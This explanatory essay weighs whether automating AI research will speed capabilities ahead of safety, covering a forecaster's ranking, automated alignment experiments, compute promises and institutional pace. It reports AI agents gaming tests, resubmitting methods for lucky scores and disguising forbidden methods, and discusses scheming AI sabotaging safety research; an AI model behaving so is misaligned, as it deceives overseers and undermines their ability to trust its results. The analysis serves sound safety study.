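Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or do the same work more cheaply. Safety research is meant to keep those systems from causing harm, and one branch of it, alignment, is meant to make them behave as people intend. Both can use the same AI researchers and chips. If automation speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, companies may build powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe.

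### Ten areas of AI research, ranked

In early 2026, a forecaster spent about a week trying to predict the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times as fast. The forecast gives no dates. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning the area should be easier for AI to speed up, and then took a weighted average.

Clear feedback on success and a low need for compute each had a weight of 2.5. Relying more on engineering than on original insight had a weight of 1.5, short tasks 1, and commercial incentives 0.5. A low risk of sabotage by "scheming" AI, which secretly pursues its own goals, had a weight of 0.4, and plentiful data 0.2. The forecaster's judgement made up five-eighths of each score, and ratings by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made up the rest.

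| Area | Kind | Clear feedback | Low need for compute | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that lets models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.35 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.09 |
| Producing training data | Capabilities | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training (refining a trained model) | Capabilities | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
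| Control (limiting what a disloyal AI could do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability (what happens inside a model) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training (a model's initial training) | Capabilities | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising smarter AI) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so the forecaster expects most capabilities areas to speed up first. Pre-training is the exception because its experiments are so expensive.

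The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Better feedback puts capabilities research ahead by about 1.2 points, but its need for compute reduces that lead by about 1.1. Most of the remaining lead comes from engineering, commercial incentives and the risk of sabotage. Without the feedback factor, the two groups would nearly tie, so the forecast depends heavily on capabilities research keeping its clear measures of success.

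The forecaster admits that the result is sensitive to the weights and that the scores are uncertain. The ratings from the three AI models are a weak check, since models trained on similar text may give similar ratings for that reason alone. The method also leaves out how many researchers can work in parallel, which steps still need people, and whether problems get harder over time. A new generation of AI might also speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time, in which case the order would hardly matter.

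### Will capabilities research keep its clear feedback?

A critic of the forecast argued that capabilities research will become harder to test as AI improves. Researchers usually compare models by giving them difficult tasks. Once models can do almost anything that takes a few hours, researchers will need much longer tasks to tell which model is better, and each test could take a week. They would have to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute.

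The critic made exceptions for pre-training, which already has a good substitute in how well a model predicts text, and for efficiency research, which can hold a model's abilities fixed. If the feedback scores of the other three capabilities areas fell to the safety average, the lead of capabilities over safety would halve.

Safety researchers have never been able to run their most direct test, which would be to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it did. They already rely on substitutes, many of them quick, but these help only if they predict how a model will behave when the stakes are real.

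The same critic objected to averaging over the risk of sabotage, because alignment research might keep up with capabilities if the AIs doing the research are not scheming, but could fall far behind if they are. The forecaster had already halved the factor's weight because of this uncertainty. Removing the factor altogether only narrows the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94.

Another reader pointed out that some research benefits from large amounts of mediocre work. Thousands of clumsy examples of an AI hiding a security flaw in code can help researchers who work on AI control, while thousands of mediocre ideas for pre-training are probably of little use. The forecaster agreed but did not think this changed the conclusion.

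### Cheap experiments and difficult judgements

Alignment may have more to gain from extra researchers than capabilities research does. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment is held back because it has far more promising directions than human researchers to pursue them. Pre-training research, by contrast, often has to wait for chips.

Suppose experiments make up 70% of the cost of a capabilities project and 20% of the cost of a safety project, and AI does everything else for free. With θ at −1, the formula for research bottlenecks gives a maximum speed-up of about twofold for the capabilities project and 25-fold for the safety project. But if people also have to judge what the safety results mean, and this makes up another 40% of the cost, the safety project's maximum falls to 2.8-fold.

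Because developers can't safely put a new model in a position to do serious harm to see what happens, they have to test its honesty or study its internal workings, then judge what the results imply about its behaviour elsewhere. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such judgements are common in alignment and that people often get them wrong.

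Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult. If ten independent tests each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If the tests share the same blind spot, they could all miss the model 30% of the time. A company that wrongly treated the tests as independent would be far too confident, even if it had measured each test's error rate correctly.

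In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and the theory of relativity made them abandon it. In alignment, researchers might discover the mistake only after a company had released a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could make mistakes harder to find even if no AI is scheming. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same errors. The argument is mostly theoretical, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models are fairly easy to catch. If they are right about later models, safety research could quickly produce results that no one has good reason to trust.

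Safety research is younger than much of capabilities research, so it may have more easy ideas left. That would make safety research more productive now, and a low β would make the advantage last. But nobody has a reliable estimate of β for safety, partly because it is unclear how to measure how far the field has advanced.

Safety research must also adapt as models change. A more capable model has more ways to misbehave and to hide it, so methods that work on one generation may fail on the next. Some of the effort therefore goes into preserving earlier gains, as in plant breeding.

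### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on training a strong AI model with guidance from a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that in seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Nine copies of Claude then closed 97% of it in five more days, for about $18,000.

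The best method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The copies of Claude had also repeatedly tried to game the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it had a single, objective measure of success.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on a wider range of problems. They chose ten ways AI models misbehave, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and helping with harmful requests. For each, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents could use the scores to improve their next attempt.

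The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten problems, and gave them up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers were paid $150.

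Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. On three of the seven problems, every human idea either failed to score above zero or made the model noticeably worse at other tasks. A few rounds of testing might have fixed those flaws.

The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. The agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed an average of 20%, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

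Another experiment in the study is more relevant to whether safety can keep pace, because it used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could have replaced Anthropic's whole alignment process, which must also address problems outside the ten.

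The study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise forbidden methods, which is more worrying, although none of those attempts reached the top three.

These results are good evidence that AI can speed up safety research once somebody has turned a problem into a reliable score, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to measure. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is narrower and mentions only "well-characterized" failures.

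Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time. Testing a fix could then take many long experiments, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. The forecast's critic expected long tests to hold back capabilities research instead. The field that finds better short tests would lose less time.

### How much compute does safety get?

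If safety research starts out small, it could gain a lot from a modest shift in compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 safety researchers and 19,000 capabilities researchers, and adds 180,000 AI researchers who are each as good as a person. If 5% of the AI researchers work on safety, effort in both fields rises tenfold and, with λ at 0.75, both initially move 5.6 times as fast. If 20% work on safety, safety research moves 15 times as fast and capabilities research still moves 5 times as fast.

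This example assumes that AI can do all the work in both fields. If human judgement limits the pace of safety research, giving it a larger share of compute will achieve much less. Even so, shifting compute to safety research would be a cheap way to put differential technological development into practice.

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of this kind in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI smarter than people and promised it 20% of the compute "we've secured to date" over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and the company disbanded it in May 2024.

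The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get an equal amount each year or most of it in the fourth year. The 20% applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply had grown 3.3-fold a year after that, like the world's stock of AI computing power, the whole promised amount would have been less than 2% of OpenAI's total after two years.

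In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). That category is much broader than one team's research. Critics objected that people had understood the original promise to be for the Superalignment team, which is also the most natural reading of the 2023 announcement.

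The broader wording matters because some safety work protects against today's models without helping researchers learn how to align later ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. Monitoring could therefore meet much of a 20% target without any compute going to alignment research. The post doesn't report how much compute alignment research receives.

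After a security incident, OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to newly secured computers first, while many other projects waited. It also paused some training for two weeks. A company can therefore help safety research keep up by slowing capabilities research, though a short pause helps only if safety researchers use the time well.

### How could we tell if safety was falling behind?

METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this doesn't show whether safety research sped up by the same amount. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects, and recommends three for comparing safety research with capabilities research.

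Companies could test AI on typical tasks from safety research and capabilities research. This is fairly easy, but most existing tests cover software engineering, so somebody would first have to develop more safety tasks. Companies could also run trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. These would give better evidence but cost much more because they need skilled participants.

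Staff surveys are the easiest option. A company could regularly ask its safety and pre-training teams how much faster AI makes them. The answers might be misleading, since people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Even if both teams really worked three times as fast, safety research could fall behind if each advance in capabilities created new safety problems.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how they divide their compute, and suggest that governments could collect these figures confidentially and publish industry totals. A breakdown separating alignment research from monitoring would make promises like OpenAI's much easier to check. Regular measurements could soon become urgent, because Anthropic has told investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to thezvi's *AI #193*.

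### People and institutions don't speed up

Even if safety research keeps pace, people still have to decide what to do with its results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. For people, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

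They use the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, and its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a delay that long would span nearly ten months of progress at today's rate.

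AI could help institutions respond faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that better forecasting tools would help institutions adapt, and that rapid progress could push governments to make reforms. It could also push them to rush out rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but they think the speed of human thought and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions.

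Some of these limits are easier to change than others. A legislature could shorten a notice period, and AI could help outsiders prepare their objections in the shorter time. It is harder to speed up negotiations between people who don't trust each other, or to learn quickly from a policy whose effects take years to appear. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend removing obstacles to the use of AI in government and designing new institutions before progress speeds up.

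Faster advice is also useful only if officials have good reason to trust it. An AI could summarise a thousand pages of safety evidence in a minute, but officials who can't judge whether its conclusion is right have the same problem as the alignment researchers.
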